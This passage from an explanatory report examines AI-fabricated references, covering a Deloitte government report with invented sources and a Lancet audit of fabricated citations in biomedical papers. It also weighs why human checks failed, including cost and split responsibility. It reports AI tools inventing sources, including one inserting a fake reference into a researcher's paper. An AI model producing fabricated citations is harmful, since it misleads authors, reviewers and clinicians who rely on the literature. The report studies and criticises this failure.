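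Pan and colleagues class this mainly as a failure of a technical component, because the AI generated text without real sources behind it. That describes how the errors arose, but by 2025 it was well known that language models invent references. The failure was in the human check before release. Anyone at Deloitte or the department could have discovered the problem in minutes by searching for the Crawford book. The fourth of the five questions, which asks who looked up each source and when, would have been the most useful here.

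Deloitte may be right that its findings stand, since much of the work was comparing software with the law. But its statement of assurance listed a review of academic literature among its methods. If Deloitte could remove the invented sources without changing any findings, they had done little to support those findings. In November 2025, Fortune reported that another Deloitte report, written for a government in Canada, contained fabricated research.

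### Fabricated references in medical papers

The Deloitte errors came to light because one reader knew the field. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and his colleagues looked for the same fault systematically and published the results in *The Lancet* in May 2026. Topaz had a personal reason to do so. According to *AI hallucinations are infiltrating expert work* (Bove, 2026), an AI tool Topaz was using to polish a paper inserted a fabricated source without his noticing, and the journal queried the reference before publication.

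The researchers examined 2.5 million papers published between January 2023 and February 2026 in the open-access part of PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical research. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* describes the method:

1. Software took the identification number attached to each reference and retrieved the official record for that number.
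2. It compared the title in the record with the title in the paper.
3. Where the two didn't match, it applied filters to remove false alarms, such as abbreviated titles.
4. It searched for the remaining titles in four databases, including Google Scholar. If a title was in none of them, the researchers counted the reference as fabricated. If the title existed but had the wrong number, they counted an ordinary error.

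The study found 4,046 fabricated references among 97.1 million, spread across 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one rose about tenfold, from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in 2026 (up to 18 February). News reports often mention a 12-fold rise, which seems to refer to the number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers.

Most of the affected papers (91%) had only one or two fabricated references, which fits careless use of AI better than wholesale fraud. But in one paper on urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references that the researchers checked were fake, each fitted to the topic and attributed to real urologists. Another 11 papers in one surgical journal shared two core authors and had 15 fabricated references on unrelated subjects, which suggests a paper mill, a business that sells fraudulent papers.

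The study can't determine how many of the fabricated references came from AI. The rise began in mid-2024, about when papers written with the new tools would have started to appear, but the researchers say that more paper mills or changes in which journals the archive covers could also have contributed. About 91% of the references the software flagged were fabricated. The researchers did not estimate how many it missed, and they left out references without PubMed identifiers, as Practical Neurology notes. The true number could therefore be considerably higher. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) cites a *Nature* estimate that tens of thousands of publications from 2025, in all fields, might contain invalid AI-generated references.

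Three checks failed in these papers. First, the authors submitted references they hadn't looked up. Next, peer reviewers missed the fabricated ones, because checking that references exist isn't a standard part of peer review. CIDRAP cites earlier reviews that found errors of some kind in about a quarter of references in medical journals. Finally, publishers rarely corrected the papers after publication. The University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references in nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical articles* reports that publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers at the time of the audit. Other papers had already cited some of the fabricated references, and some had reached systematic reviews, which doctors use to decide on treatment.

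The first failure matters most because the authors are the only people expected to know every source. Peer reviewers assess whether the argument is sound, and a journal can reasonably expect the cited papers to exist.

### Testing the explanations

Vague principles, a popular explanation for the gap, help explain why so few organisations have defined failure, since a developer can't tell from the word "reliable" what to count. But they can't explain either of these cases, because the rule "cite only sources that exist" is clear and everyone involved already accepted it.

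Cost explains the absence of some checks better than others. Reviewing 10,000 refunds a month is expensive because it takes two full-time employees. Checking references takes an author much less time: the papers in the *Lancet* study had about 39 checkable references each, which would take around 40 minutes at a minute per reference. Journal editors would need far longer. At the early 2026 rate, an editor would have to look up about 6,800 references to find one fabrication, which would take 114 hours. Authors or software should do this work, and neither would need much time or money.

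Human review became rarer as output tripled at the software company He and colleagues studied, and pressure to release quickly probably contributed. That explanation is less convincing for Deloitte. The last round of clearance took only a few days, but the review had run for about six months, and somebody could have checked the references as they were added.

The tools for checking references exist. The databases are open to anyone, and Topaz's team showed that software can search millions of papers. According to Bove, some journals already use such software, but enforcement varies widely. AI agents' work is harder to check because there is no database of correct refund decisions to search. Even so, an organisation can plant 100 errors and count how many its reviewers find without any special technology.

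Most of the evidence fits the explanation that responsibility is split among several parties. Deloitte wrote the report and the department cleared it, so each could assume that the other had checked. A paper's several authors, reviewers and editors could make the same assumption about one another. Staufer and colleagues describe a similar problem with business agents, where the platform's seller can't foresee every use and the company using it can't inspect the model. One of the CSIRO developers went further and said that whether a system works in ten years "is not under our control [...] and we shouldn't really care about it".

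But people also skip checks when only one person is responsible. Bove reports that a 2026 book about AI and truth, written solely by Steven Rosenbaum, contained more than half a dozen misattributed or invented quotations. Disclosing his use of AI in the acknowledgments didn't ensure that he checked the quotations either.

In all these cases, the person responsible for the check faced little consequence for skipping it, at least until someone else found the error. Deloitte kept more than three quarters of its fee, and most of the affected papers have not been corrected. But weak penalties don't fully explain the problem, because lawyers risk fines and public embarrassment for fabricated citations and still file them. Penalties work poorly when people don't expect to be caught, so an organisation should probably begin by making missed errors visible.

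### Where organisations have enforced the principle

Governments can require human authentication directly. Li, Zhao and colleagues discuss Chinese rules from 2022 that prohibit automatically generated prescriptions in online healthcare and make an identifiable physician responsible for each prescription. A rule like this makes clear who must approve a prescription, but it doesn't show whether physicians examine each one before approving it. To find that out, an inspector would have to measure what share of faulty prescriptions they catch.

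The journal that questioned Topaz's reference is a smaller but more complete example. Someone assigned to check found the error before publication and sent it back to the author, who could correct it. The author, an AI researcher who knew about fabricated references, had missed this one.
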